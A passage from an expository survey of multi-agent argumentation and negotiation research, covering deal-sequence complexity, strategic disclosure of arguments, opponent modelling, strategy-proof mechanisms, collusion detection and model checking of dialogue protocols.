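Suppose the proposal is a delivery at six o'clock. Agent 1 objects that the bay will be in use, and agent 2 denies that this is a problem. Agent 3 then objects that nobody will be free to unload. Agent 2 answers that the night shift can do it, and agent 3 denies this. With one agent on each side, the answer doesn't count. Agent 1 agrees with agent 2 about the night shift, but stays silent because it opposes the delivery and speaking up would help it go ahead. The proposal fails, although most of the agents disagree with each objection.

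This result matches a simple vote, because two of the three agents oppose six o'clock. But in another of Bonzon and Maudet's examples, a single supporter defeats two opponents. The opponents have different objections, so the supporter can cancel each one with a denial. In some debates, the winner also depends on which move the authority picks first, so an agent could affect the outcome just by answering quickly.

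Bonzon and Maudet prove that a side gains no advantage when its agents add their support to an attack that already counts, and that doing so can even make it lose the debate. An attack that helps a side at one point may hurt it later, and the extra support can leave the side unable to remove it. Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, later studied debates in which agents can learn new arguments from each other and, in one version, vote. They still described behaviour in such settings as largely unexplored.

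### How three agents can negotiate forever

Without a public board, even three agents may never finish. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2013), in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*, give an example in which three agents want to exchange resources. The resources could be delivery slots:

| Agent | Slot it has | Preferences, best first | Its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evening | Morning, noon, evening | Evening for agent 2's noon |
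| 2 | Noon | Evening, morning, noon | Noon for agent 3's morning |
| 3 | Morning | Noon, evening, morning | Morning for agent 1's evening |

Each of the three agents knows about only one other agent's slot, and none knows the others' preferences. Each receives an offer of its favourite slot, which is better than what it asked for. The rules require an agent to withdraw its own offer before it accepts a conflicting one, so all three withdraw at the same time, leaving no offers to accept. Each then makes its original offer again, and the cycle repeats forever.

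Baroni and colleagues point out that two-party protocols usually guarantee that a dialogue ends by letting both parties see every move and making them accept rules such as a ban on repetition. Those guarantees don't carry over to three agents that can't see all the messages and may reasonably repeat an offer when circumstances change. Banning repeated offers would end this negotiation, but it would leave all three agents with their least favourite slots, even though a three-way swap would give each of them its first choice.

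The cycle depends on the agents acting at the same time. Suppose agent 1 withdraws its offer and accepts agent 3's before agent 3 can withdraw. Agent 3 then has the evening slot and can exchange it for agent 2's noon slot, which also gives everyone their first choice. Adding short random delays might be enough to break the cycle, provided the agents find out who has which slot.

Baroni and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method for working out which arguments survive can be *self-stabilising* in a fully open system, where any number of agents can come and go, communicate freely and act at their own pace. A self-stabilising method is certain to settle on a correct result from any starting point.

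### When small deals take too long

Even if every negotiation ends, agents may need very many deals to reach a good result. Endriss and Maudet's *On the Communication Complexity of Multilateral Trading* (2005) separates the number of deals from the number of messages needed to agree on each one.

In the standard model, agents exchange items they can't share, and each agent assigns a value to every possible set of items. A deal is *rational* if it increases the agents' total value, because the agents that gain can compensate any that lose. Since every rational deal raises the total, the agents never return to an earlier distribution. Two agents can divide 20 items in 1,048,576 ways, so they can make at most 1,048,575 rational deals.

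That limit may seem too high to matter, but the worst case is surprisingly close to it. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, studied deals that transfer one item at a time. For two agents and *m* items, where *m* is at least seven, he constructed cases that need at least

(77/256) × 2^*m* − 2

deals. With 20 items, this is 315,390.

Dunne illustrates the construction with four items. Agent 1 starts with nothing and should end up with items 1, 2 and 4. It could get them in a single deal, but one-item deals require seven steps:

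1. It receives item 1.
2. It receives item 3.
3. It receives item 2.
4. It gives back item 1.
5. It receives item 4.
6. It gives back item 3.
7. It receives item 1 again.

The total value rises by one at each step, from 1 to 8. The agents can't take a shortcut, because every distribution off this path has a total value of zero, and two distributions on the path are one transfer apart only if they are consecutive. Coding theorists had already studied long paths of this kind, which they call *snake-in-the-box* codes.

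Dunne acknowledges that the values in these examples are highly artificial. He obtains a slightly weaker exponential bound under the more natural assumption that extra items never make a set less valuable. The exponential growth disappears if each item has a fixed value to each agent, regardless of what else the agent has. Every rational deal then moves an item to an agent that values it more. With 30 agents, an item can move at most 29 times, so ten items need at most 290 deals. Long sequences therefore require items whose values depend on each other, such as a van that is useful only with a driver.

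### Can the agents get there at all?

Small rational deals can't reach some good distributions, because every sequence of small deals that leads there includes one that lowers the total. Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence (2005) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether rational one-item deals can lead two agents from one distribution to a given better one. Allowing a larger fixed number of items per deal doesn't remove the difficulty.

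Their proof turns a logical formula into a negotiation. Each basic proposition has one item that represents "true" and another that represents "false". Agent 1 starts with no items and should end up with all of them. The values are set so that each transfer raises the total, except that the transfer giving agent 1 exactly half the items does so only if its items represent an assignment that makes the formula true. Any successful sequence of deals has to pass through this halfway point, so it reveals such an assignment.

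Dunne and Chevaleyre later showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The table combines the results of the two studies.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a distribution with a higher total value exist? | NP-complete |
| Is this distribution Pareto-optimal? | Co-NP-complete |
| Can rational one-item deals lead from here to this better distribution? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can they lead from here to some optimal distribution? | PSPACE-complete |
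| Do they always end at an optimal distribution, whatever the start and the order of deals? | Co-NP-complete |

Planning a series of small deals can therefore be harder than finding a better distribution directly. Dunne and Chevaleyre use this to challenge the idea that local negotiation avoids the computation of a central auction. Agents can instead accept any deal that helps now, without planning the whole series, but they may then get stuck at a poor distribution.

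A minimum gain per deal would at least limit the number of deals. If every deal must raise the total by £1 or more, and the total can't rise by more than £1,000, there can be at most 1,000 deals. Dunne and colleagues make a similar point about cases in which the total can take only a few different values. But a minimum can also block a small improvement that would have made a larger one possible.

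### Ways to limit the growth

Karunatillake and colleagues limit the growth partly by allowing only two agents in each dialogue. Thirty agents can form 435 pairs, but 4,060 groups of three and 27,405 groups of four. However, pairs can miss agreements that a larger group would find. If each agent in the slot example cared only about getting its favourite slot, no two agents could make a swap that helped both, while the three-way swap would satisfy everyone.

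Payments would help in that case, since agent 1 could pay agent 3 to accept a slot it doesn't want, but they don't solve the problem in general. Dunne proved that a single deal among *k* agents can achieve a result that would take exponentially many rational deals if each involved at most *k* − 1 agents. No series of rational deals could reach the same result if each involved at most *k* − 2. For example, a single four-way deal may achieve a result that no series of rational two-way deals can, even with payments.

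Attaching commitments to roles also reduces how much a society has to record. If each of 30 agents had separate commitments to every other agent for three capabilities, the society would need 2,610 penalty values. With three roles, it needs 18 values and a 90-entry list of who acts which role. With 20 roles, the values and the list total up to 1,740 entries, so the reduction is much smaller. Roles leave out differences between individuals. If a supervisor agrees to give one student an extra month, that promise needs a separate record, and defining a new role for every such exception would remove most of the reduction.

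A mediator can find agreements that pairs of agents miss. In *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, Damamme, Beynier and colleagues call *top trading cycles* the undisputed method of choice when each agent has exactly one item. Every agent points to the holder of the item it likes best. This always creates at least one loop, and the agents in a loop exchange items and leave. The others then repeat the process. In the slot example, agent 1 points to agent 3, agent 3 to agent 2, and agent 2 to agent 1, so a mediator would find the three-way swap in the first round. Thirty agents need at most 30 rounds, because at least one leaves in each round.

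The disadvantage is that the agents must tell the mediator their preferences. In this procedure they have no reason to lie, but this isn't true in general when agents have several items each. A mediator for more complicated exchanges may have to run an auction and solve the NP-hard problem of choosing among the bids. Dunne and Chevaleyre add that somebody has to agree to be the auctioneer, and that the bidders have to comply with the result. A simpler bidding language makes the auctioneer's computation easier, but it may leave no set of bids that fit together. An auction that collects only bids also leaves out the agents' reasons, so it wouldn't have corrected the buyer who overestimated the price of a flight to Sydney.

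Electronic institutions specify more of the organisation in their rules. Researchers in Barcelona developed them in the 1990s, using a fish auction as an early model. The designer divides the activity into *scenes*, such as registration, bidding and payment, each with its own protocol. An agent's role determines which scenes it can enter and what it can say there, and a program called a *governor* checks its messages. A hundred new buyers can join the auction without any new rules, because they all have the same role.

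An institution could also prevent the carrier's problem with its five customers by refusing to register a job that conflicts with an earlier one. Checking each new job against the existing ones would be fast. But if the shop and the school booked first, the carrier would have to turn away the other three customers, whose jobs are worth more in total. The institution could let the carrier cancel earlier bookings for a fee, but the carrier's agent would then have to work out which ones to cancel. Fixed scenes can also rule out useful agreements that the designer didn't foresee. If the trading scene allows only one buyer and one seller, the three agents can't propose their three-way swap, even if they all know it would give them the slots they want.

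## How hard is it to choose the best thing to say?

An agent can follow every rule of a protocol and still talk itself into losing. Suppose a van reached the shop late, and the two agents are arguing about whether the carrier owes a late fee:

1. The carrier's agent claims that it owes no fee.
2. The shop's agent asks why.
3. The carrier's agent argues that the bridge was closed, since its driver saw the council's notice the evening before.
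4. The shop's agent argues that the carrier does owe the fee, since the contract requires a carrier that knows of a closure a day ahead to choose another route.

The third move is legal, true and relevant. But the shop's agent didn't know when the carrier had learned of the closure, so it couldn't have made its argument without that move. The carrier's agent could have proved the closure from the council's website without mentioning the driver.

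In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues give a similar example from the questioning of witnesses. Investigators find a suspect's identity card near a murder scene, and the suspect says it was stolen. The suspect later claims to have been at a facility at the time of the murder. Nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the prosecutor can use the alibi to argue that the card wasn't stolen.

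An agent therefore has to consider what arguments the other side could build from what it says, as well as building its own. The simulated agents that withheld unwelcome roles faced a simple version of this choice about what to say.

### When tactics decide the outcome

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, asked how much the result of a dialogue depends on what the agents choose to say and in what order, when their knowledge stays the same. They used the short protocols for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion. Their agents were thoughtful and skeptical, meaning that they asserted and accepted only what they had an acceptable argument for.

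Even these strict agents can agree on something that their combined knowledge refutes. Suppose the carrier's agent argues that a van can come to the shop because van 7 is free. This agent also knows that the bridge is closed, and the shop's agent knows that vans need the bridge to get there, but neither knows the other's fact. Together, the two facts give a strong argument that no van can come. Neither agent has a reason to bring up the bridge, so the shop's agent accepts the claim.

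The order of the arguments can matter too. Suppose the Thursday rota lists both van 7 and Ann, who has her own van, as free, which gives the carrier's agent two arguments that a van can call. The shop's agent already believes that van 7 is free and that van 7 and Ann are never free at the same time. If the carrier's agent argues from van 7 first, the shop's agent accepts. If it argues from Ann first, the shop's agent can object that van 7 is free, so Ann is not. Switching to van 7 then doesn't help, because the shop's agent can now object that Ann is free, so van 7 is not.

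Parsons and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants agents with some rhetorical skill may be glad that tactics work, while one who thinks of a dialogue as something like an auction will want the outcome to depend only on what the agents know. They argue that the order of moves is irrelevant if and only if the agents accept everything their pooled knowledge supports and nothing else. Agents who meet that condition will reach the same outcome in any order. But the claim that they must meet it whenever order is irrelevant assumes that they could have raised any missing counter-argument, which a rigid protocol may prevent.

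Making both agents state everything they know would remove tactics, but it wastes messages and computation. Stating only what is relevant to the topic would reduce both, but Parsons and colleagues could not see how to identify those statements systematically, since a statement's connection to the topic may become clear at any point. Parsons, McBurney and colleagues later studied relevance in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*.

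If an agent may choose its messages tactically, it needs some measure of which message is best. Dunne and McBurney (2003), in *Concepts of Optimal Utterance in Dialogue*, studied one such measure, the length of the dialogue that follows. They proved that deciding whether a message leads to the shortest possible dialogue is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard. A short dialogue is not always good for the speaker, because conceding is often the quickest way to end an argument.

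### Choosing which rules to reveal

Governatori and colleagues studied agents that try to win a dispute by reasoning in defeasible logic, whose rules allow exceptions. The two agents share the facts and some of the rules, and each also has private rules. At each turn, an agent adds some of its private rules to the public ones, and the public rules must then prove its side. An agent that can't do this loses.

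If the agents had no private rules, a program could work out in linear time which side the rules favour. The game would end in one move, and the agents would have nothing to choose.

When agents keep their rules private, an agent can hurt its own case by revealing too much. Suppose the carrier's agent wants to prove that a van can call. Both agents know that van 7 is free, that it is Thursday and that the bridge on the route is low. The carrier's agent has a private rule that a van can normally call when van 7 is free. It also has two private rules about Ann: she normally works on Thursdays, and a van can normally call when she works. The shop's agent has private rules that Ann normally takes the tall van when she works, and that a tall van and a low bridge normally rule out a delivery. If the carrier's agent mentions only van 7, the shop's agent can't use its rules, because nobody has shown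 that Ann is working. If the carrier's agent also argues that Ann is working, the shop's agent can use its rules to argue against the delivery.

In other cases an agent does better by saying more. Suppose the shop's agent can argue that a council notice normally means roadworks, and that roadworks on a Thursday normally rule out a delivery. The argument from van 7 is then no longer enough. But if the carrier's agent adds that there are normally no roadworks on Thursdays, this rule and the one about council notices cancel out, and the objection fails. So an agent can't rely on always saying as little as possible, or on always saying everything.

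Governatori and colleagues proved that choosing which private rules to reveal is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check any proposed set of rules in linear time. To show that it is NP-hard, they translate into it a problem already known to be NP-complete, which asks whether an agent can drop some of its intentions so that it fulfils a particular obligation without neglecting any others. Each intention becomes a private rule, and dropping an intention corresponds to withholding that rule. The translated problem is only a fixed number of times larger than the original, so a fast method for choosing rules would also give a fast method for choosing intentions.

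The problem is hard because the number of possible sets doubles with every extra private rule. The agent only has to determine whether some set of its own rules would put it ahead now, so the opponent's hidden rules aren't part of the problem. Guessing how the opponent will reply is an additional task, which the agent must do to tell a winning set from one that backfires, as in the case of Ann and the low bridge.

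The paper also discusses a version in which the opponent only has to block the claim, without proving the opposite, and calls the opponent's problem co-NP-complete. This looks like a slip, because a program can still check a proposed set quickly, which puts the problem in NP. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, lists the corresponding problem for Dung's grounded extension as NP-complete.

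### Planning against a model of the opponent

An agent that looks further ahead tries to find a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Practical programs make the problem smaller with an *opponent model*, an estimate of what the other agent knows or how it is likely to reply.

Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *Optimization of Probabilistic Argumentation With Markov Decision Models*, assume that an agent can estimate the replies, perhaps from earlier conversations. They use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of making a series of choices when the results are uncertain. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward. Their method has four steps:

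1. Write down when the opponent can use each reply, and with what probability.
2. Define the states. Each state records which arguments are public, what the agent itself knows and what the opponent knows. Only the last part is hidden.
3. Give the agent a reward for reaching its goal and a small cost for every move, so that it prefers short debates.
4. Remove whatever can't affect the result, such as arguments that nobody can use, and then solve what remains.

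The solution specifies what the agent should say after each possible reply. In the main example, the agent wants to establish that e-sport is a sport. The opponent usually objects that it isn't a physical activity. The agent could answer that e-sport takes concentration and tires the players, but the opponent can reply that work does too. The computed strategy is instead to say that not all sports are physical. If the opponent then objects that the International Olympic Committee doesn't recognise e-sport, the agent brings up chess.

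This debate has only eight arguments, yet the direct translation has about 4.3 billion states. With every reduction applied, the program solved it in 0.56 seconds. With any single reduction it was still running after 30 minutes. Hadoux and colleagues also generated examples of increasing size:

| Arguments | Time without reductions | Time with all reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 22 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
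| 7 | Over 30 minutes | 6.7 seconds |
| 8 | Over 30 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 9 | Over 30 minutes | Over 30 minutes |

They thought it very unlikely that the method could handle more than about a dozen arguments. The method also depends on the estimated probabilities, which may be inaccurate for an opponent the agent has never met.

Black, Coles and Hampson, in *Planning for Persuasion*, make no assumption about how the opponent chooses its replies. Their agent has a list of the sets of arguments the opponent might know, with a probability for each. It looks for a plan that is certain to work against some of these possible opponents, and tries to make their combined probability as high as it can.

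One way to make the search manageable is to consider only *simple strategies*, in which the agent fixes a sequence of moves in advance and makes the next one only when it is losing. With eight arguments, there are 94,586 simple strategies, compared with about 10^308 strategies in total.

One of their examples, restated in terms of the van, shows how much the timing of a disclosure can matter. The carrier's agent wants to establish that a van can come. The shop's agent might object that no driver is free (probability 0.4), that the bridge is closed (0.5), or both (0.1). The carrier's agent can answer the first objection by saying that Ann is free, and the second by saying that she crossed the bridge this morning on her way to the dentist. But the shop's agent can infer from the second answer that Ann is still at the dentist, and so isn't free.

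| Plan | Certain to work against | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Say that Ann is free | The objection about drivers | 0.4 |
| Say that Ann is free and that she crossed the bridge | The objection about the bridge | 0.5 |
| Say that Ann is free, and mention the bridge only if the shop raises it | Either objection alone | 0.9 |

Black and colleagues use an automated planner for the search, a program that looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. One kind of action asserts an argument. A second simulates every reply that every possible opponent could make. A third adds up the probabilities of the opponents that have no successful reply left. Whenever the planner finds a plan, it searches again for one with a higher probability of success, until none exists.

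With 13 arguments and eight possible opponents, the planner took a little over 200 seconds on average for each of two difficult families of examples. Trying every simple strategy took about 16 minutes in the first family and around an hour in the second. The probability of guaranteed success averaged 0.23 in the first family and 0.76 in the second. These probabilities are minimums, because a plan may also work against an opponent that plays badly.

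The agent did clearly worse when it gave information away. In one set of examples with 11 arguments, the average probability fell from 0.66 to 0.47 when the opponent could infer up to two new arguments from what it heard. When the agent didn't know which arguments the opponent had and had to allow for all 64 possible sets, the planner failed to finish the 13-argument examples within an hour.

Black and colleagues cite a study of 19 online debates with an average of 11 arguments each, which suggests that their program can handle debates of realistic size. This holds for the average debate, but half a dozen more arguments could make a debate too large for the program. The guarantee also no longer holds if the opponent uses an argument that isn't in the model.

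Their planner needed about two seconds for the nine-argument example that Hadoux and colleagues' program could not solve, but the two programs solve different problems, because Hadoux and colleagues' strategies can vary with the opponent's replies, while a simple strategy is fixed from the start. *Generating Policies for Persuasion Dialogues* (Daub, 2018) builds on simple strategies to produce plans that react to the opponent and update the model of what the opponent knows. *Strategic Sequences of Arguments for Persuasion Using Decision Trees* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2017) represents the dialogue as a tree of choices and compares rules for choosing a branch when the model of the listener may be wrong.

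### Opponent models for language models

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) estimates what a person believes from the record of an argumentative dialogue, and *BEDA* (2025) uses estimates of the other party's beliefs to constrain what a model says. *ARGUS* (2026) plans a text as a series of subtopics. Each subtopic has main claims, optional evidence and a likely rebuttal from the audience, so that the text can answer it in advance.

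Choosing better replies doesn't necessarily win a formal dialogue. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 political debates under rules adapted from Prakken's persuasion games. The debaters were 13 students and three language models, with each model in three versions. The basic version wrote its replies directly. The second listed the permitted replies, drafted sentences for them, and picked the most persuasive ones. The third also looked up examples in a database of arguments.

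Readers who compared excerpts found all nine versions of the models more persuasive than any of the students. Under the game's rules, however, a student came first and five students were in the top ten. Adding the selection steps moved Grok 3 up from twelfth to third under those rules, but moved GPT-4o down from fourth to eleventh. When the database was added to the selection steps, readers ranked GPT-4o first, but it came thirteenth under the rules.

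The ranking under the rules is weak evidence about reasoning, because the study used each model's own output to determine whether that model had conceded. A model that concedes easily would rank low however good its arguments were. The three models were also well behind the best ones available when the study appeared, so the ranking doesn't show the limits of current systems.

### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

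An agent has less need to search for clever moves if the rules reward it for revealing everything it knows. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) applied economists' auction-design methods to argument. In the simplest version, each agent submits its arguments to a judge instead of taking turns with the others. The judge then computes the grounded extension and announces which arguments it accepts.

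Such a procedure is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than by telling the truth, whatever the others submit. Telling the truth is then a *dominant strategy*. Rahwan and Larson call this a very robust solution because it requires no assumptions about what the agents know or whether they expect each other to be rational.

Using the grounded extension isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose that the carrier's agent cares only about the first of these arguments:

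- The carrier's agent argues that van 7 can call on Thursday.
- A rival's agent argues that van 7 will be in the garage for repairs that day.
- The shop's agent argues that the garage does no repairs on Thursdays.
- The carrier's agent knows that the garage is making an exception this week.

If the carrier's agent submits both of its arguments, the second defeats the shop's argument, so the rival's argument stands and the carrier's first argument fails. If the agent withholds the second argument, which raises the exception, the shop's argument defeats the rival's and the carrier gets what it wants.

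Rahwan and Larson's result excludes cases like this one. It requires that no agent has arguments that attack each other, directly or through a chain of other arguments. It also assumes that each agent wants as many of its own arguments as possible to survive, and that agents can hide arguments but not invent them. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé later worked out when honesty is the best strategy for agents that care about one particular argument, and gave the first analysis of agents that can lie (*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*). Pan, Larson and Rahwan looked for similar conditions under the preferred standard, where a dispute can have several acceptable outcomes (*Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*).

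Once the judge has the arguments, it can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time. But the conditions are hard to check, because a designer can't inspect the agents' private arguments in advance to see whether any of them conflict, and the chain that links two of an agent's arguments may run through arguments that belong to others. The agents also have to trust the judge with everything they know, which a carrier may not want to do if the judge belongs to the shop.

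### Does hardness protect against manipulation?

If honesty isn't guaranteed to benefit an agent, a designer might hope that cheating is too hard to compute. Maher studied two ways to corrupt a dispute: *espionage*, in which one agent secretly learns the other's arguments, and *collusion*, in which the two agents agree on the winner beforehand and act out the dispute. Collusion could happen if the shop's owner uses an agent from another company that has an arrangement with the carrier.

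One of Maher's examples goes roughly like this. The carrier's agent claims that the van was on time. The shop's agent answers that the shop's clock showed ten to ten. The carrier's agent says that the clock runs fast, and the shop's agent wins by replying that an engineer corrected it on Wednesday. The shop's agent could lose on purpose just by adding to its first answer that the engineer was off sick on Wednesday. This would make its winning reply useless, and the remark would look like carelessness.

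Maher proposes a standard for detecting padding. A move must contain no unnecessary arguments, meaning that the agent couldn't have dropped any of them and still been ahead. He proves that an honest agent loses nothing by following this standard, because some move without padding is always at least as good. A stricter standard that required the smallest possible number of arguments would hurt honest agents, because a single argument that answers two objections may be easier to defeat than two separate answers.

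Under the new standard and the grounded extension, the problems compare as follows:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a set of arguments that puts the agent ahead | NP-complete |
| Play a whole dispute honestly | Delta-2-complete (a polynomial number of NP questions) |
| Stage a dispute in which the loser appears honest | Sigma-2-complete |
| Find a winning strategy after learning the other side's arguments | PSPACE-complete |

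Corruption is therefore harder than honest play, on the usual assumption that these classes differ. Maher also shows that no standard can expose every case of collusion. Sometimes an honest agent has two equally reasonable replies, one that wins and one that loses, and a colluding agent can choose the losing one.

These results offer less protection than they seem to, because they describe how difficulty grows in the worst cases, and real disputes may have only a dozen arguments. Black and colleagues' planner gives an idea of what a spy could do. Given a single possible opponent, and therefore the exact arguments the other side had, it found the best simple strategy for 13 arguments in an average of 13 to 23 seconds. Colluders can also prepare the whole dispute in advance, and because they need only one sequence of moves that works, they can pick an easy case.

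Honest agents have to answer whatever the other side says in the time available. Each turn may require solving an NP-complete problem and then checking the move for unnecessary arguments. An honest agent that runs out of time loses a dispute it could have won. An opponent with more computing power could exploit this by making the dispute as complicated as possible.

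## Can a protocol be checked before agents use it?

A designer can't control the strategies of the agents that will use a protocol, but can test the rules before publishing them. Four properties matter most:

- Every dialogue ends.
- No agent gets stuck, with the dialogue unfinished and no legal move.
- The agents can reach an agreement.
- Somebody can tell when an agent breaks the rules.

Simulations can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because they cover only some of the possible dialogues. *Model checking* covers all of them. The designer describes the protocol as a finite set of states and moves and writes the property to be checked as a logical formula. A program then either confirms that the formula holds or, for many properties, produces a sequence of moves that violates it.

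### A four-message protocol as a state diagram

The computer scientist Christopher Walton, in *Model Checking Agent Dialogues*, tested a negotiation protocol with four locutions: offer, propose, accept and reject. Leaving out delays and lost messages, it has five states:

| State | Who moves | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Start | Seller | Offer (to 1) |
| 1. Buyer decides | Buyer | Accept (to 3), reject (to 4), propose (to 2) |
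| 2. Seller decides | Seller | Accept (to 3), reject (to 4), propose (to 1) |
| 3. Deal | Nobody | None |
| 4. No deal | Nobody | None |

To test whether the agents can reach an agreement, a program can work backwards from the deal:

1. It marks state 3.
2. It marks every state with at least one move to a marked state, which adds states 1 and 2.
3. It repeats the second step, which adds state 0, and stops when it finds nothing new.

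The start is marked, so agreement is possible, and it remains possible until somebody rejects.

Testing whether every dialogue ends requires a stricter rule. The program first marks states 3 and 4, then marks another state only if all its moves lead to marked states. States 1 and 2 each have a move to the other, so the program can mark neither. The property fails because a buyer and a seller can exchange proposals forever.

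Walton's full version has no fixed turns, and messages wait in a buffer until the other agent reads them. To keep the model finite, Walton ended every negotiation after 50 cycles. Walton also replaced each of the agents' private decisions with an arbitrary choice between yes and no. The checker explored both answers every time, so its results don't depend on the agents' strategies.

The test showed that Walton had wrongly assumed the seller would always find a starting price. When the seller found none, it stopped, and the buyer waited for an offer until it timed out. Walton added a type of procedure that cannot fail and used it for the price, and the protocol then passed. This is more of an assumption than a repair, because a real seller with no price would still leave the buyer waiting.

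Walton reports that model checking found problems that simulation had missed in several protocols. However, arbitrary decisions make it impossible to check for a particular outcome, such as whether a buyer with a given budget gets the van. *Verifiable Agent Dialogues* (Walton, 2005) describes using the same kind of translation to prove termination, correctness and *liveness*, meaning that something required eventually happens.

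A model checker is also only as useful as the formula the designer writes. In *Model Checking Command Dialogues*, Medellin, Atkinson and McBurney (2009) checked a protocol in which one agent gives an order and the other can question, challenge, accept or refuse it. Their model had nine states and seven locutions. They found that the agents could reach the tested outcomes, and that a receiver could still accept an order after questioning it. Their formula for termination was false in the model, so they also reported infinite loops.

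The protocol does contain loops, since the commander may reissue an order at any time. But the formula required every state to lead directly to an end state, so a protocol that always ended after two moves would have failed too. The designer needs a formula that requires every path to reach an end eventually, as the stricter marking test does. The model also left out message content, including the 76 ways the receiver can question or challenge an order.

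### Turning an argument into a machine

The content matters when a designer wants to know who can win. *Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines* (Hunter, 2014) includes the agents' arguments in the model. Each agent has a private store of information, and both can see a public store. Rules describe the possible moves. For example, if an argument is public and an agent has a private counter-argument, the agent may make the counter-argument public and remove it from its private store so that it isn't repeated.

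A program turns these rules into a finite-state machine:

1. It records the starting state, which consists of the three stores and whose turn it is.
2. It applies each rule that the agent could use, and each result is a new state. If no rule applies, the agent passes.
3. It does the same for every new state until no more appear. Two passes in a row end the dialogue.

Suppose the carrier's agent can argue that van 7 is available and that the mechanics have finished with it, while the shop's agent can argue that the van is in the garage. The state machine for their dialogue has six states in a line, linked by the three arguments and two passes. Three states are enough for a dialogue that never ends because two agents keep replacing each other's claim with its opposite.

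A designer can use the machine to determine whether a dialogue can end, whether it must end, and whether one agent can force a win. Hunter answered the last question with *minimax*, a standard method for two-player games. Each ending scores 1 if the first agent's goal is in the grounded extension and 0 if it isn't. The program works backwards from the endings, taking the highest available score when the first agent moves and the lowest when its opponent moves. Suppose the carrier's agent may argue for nine o'clock or noon, but not both, and the shop's agent has an objection only to nine. Nine scores 0 and noon scores 1, so the carrier's agent should argue for noon.

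Hunter tested the method on random disputes with 20 arguments divided between two agents. Each row of the table comes from 100 disputes, and the program stopped if it hadn't built a machine within 100 seconds.

| Average attacks per agent | Average states | Median time | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.18 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 0 |
| 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.18 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 2 |
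| 15.0 | 12.5 | 0.19 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 13 |
| 18.0 | 19.0 | 0.23 seconds | 43.4 seconds | 30 |

The typical dispute stayed easy, but the number of very hard ones rose quickly. In the last row, eight of the machines had between 80 and 163 states. The averages probably understate the growth, because they leave out disputes that timed out before producing a machine. Some of the running time was avoidable, because the program searched about a million sets of arguments to find each grounded extension when it could have used a polynomial-time algorithm.

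Each machine covers only one starting state, so a proof that the carrier wins applies only to agents with exactly those arguments. Walton's method covers every strategy but can't predict who wins. Hunter's method can predict the winner, but using it requires knowing what both sides know.

### Can a protocol guarantee a deal?

Wooldridge and Parsons's *Logic for Negotiation* analyses how hard it is to check that a protocol always produces an agreement. The main results come from their earlier paper, *Languages for Negotiation* (2000). In each round, every agent proposes a formula that describes the deals it would accept. If old proposals remain open, the agents have agreed once some deal satisfies at least one proposal from each agent.

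Two agents may reach an agreement without noticing. Suppose the shop's agent proposes "Thursday morning, with van 4 or van 7", and the carrier's agent proposes "van 7, after half past nine". Van 7 at ten o'clock on Thursday morning satisfies both proposals, though neither agent has mentioned that specific deal. Deciding whether the agents have already agreed is called the *success problem*, and it is NP-complete when proposals are written in propositional logic.

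The *guaranteed success problem* is to decide whether every negotiation that a protocol permits ends in agreement. A protocol that allows three different rounds at each of ten steps permits 59,049 negotiations, and the designer has to know that each one contains a deal. The problem has the same form as the contract in which the carrier chooses first and the shop must always have a winning answer, so it is, unsurprisingly, pi-2-complete.

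| Language of the proposals | Several rounds permitted at each step | At most one round permitted at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Full propositional logic | Pi-2-complete | NP-complete |
| Horn clauses | Co-NP-complete | In P |

These results assume that the protocol limits negotiations to a polynomial number of rounds. The problems in the right-hand column are easier because there is only one negotiation to check, but Wooldridge and Parsons consider that restriction far too severe for realistic protocols.

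They also studied a language for prices, warranties and other whole-number terms, in which agents can add numbers, compare them and say "for every" or "there is". Even the success problem for this language takes at least double exponential time in the worst case. For example, 2^(2^*n*) is about 4.3 billion when *n* is 5 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. Unlike the other hardness results, this one would hold even if P equalled NP. But it concerns the most complicated formulas in the language, and two agents that only name a price and a warranty period can compare their offers immediately.

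A designer can avoid the general problem by choosing a protocol that guarantees agreement by construction. In one such protocol, each agent starts with a list of demands on yes-or-no terms, and in every later round one agent has to relax its demands. Wooldridge and Parsons state that agreement follows within a number of rounds proportional to the number of terms. However, an agent may have to concede until the deal is worse for it than no deal.

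Wooldridge and Parsons describe a protocol with five locutions (request, offer, accept, reject and withdraw) in which two agents can repeat the same unacceptable offers forever. They add two conditions: each offer must be worse for its sender than the sender's previous ones, and an agent withdraws once the terms fall below some threshold. They state that the protocol then guarantees success. But a withdrawal ends the negotiation without a deal, so these conditions seem to guarantee only that the negotiation will end.

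### Checking what agents promise

An agreement is of little use if the rules let an agent ignore it. In *Communicative Commitments*, Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012) built a model checker for social commitments. It uses a temporal logic, in which formulas describe what happens on some or all possible future paths. The researchers added operators to this logic for one agent's commitment to another and for its fulfilment. Many earlier methods had represented a commitment as an ordinary variable, so a program could check that the commitment was recorded but not what it required.

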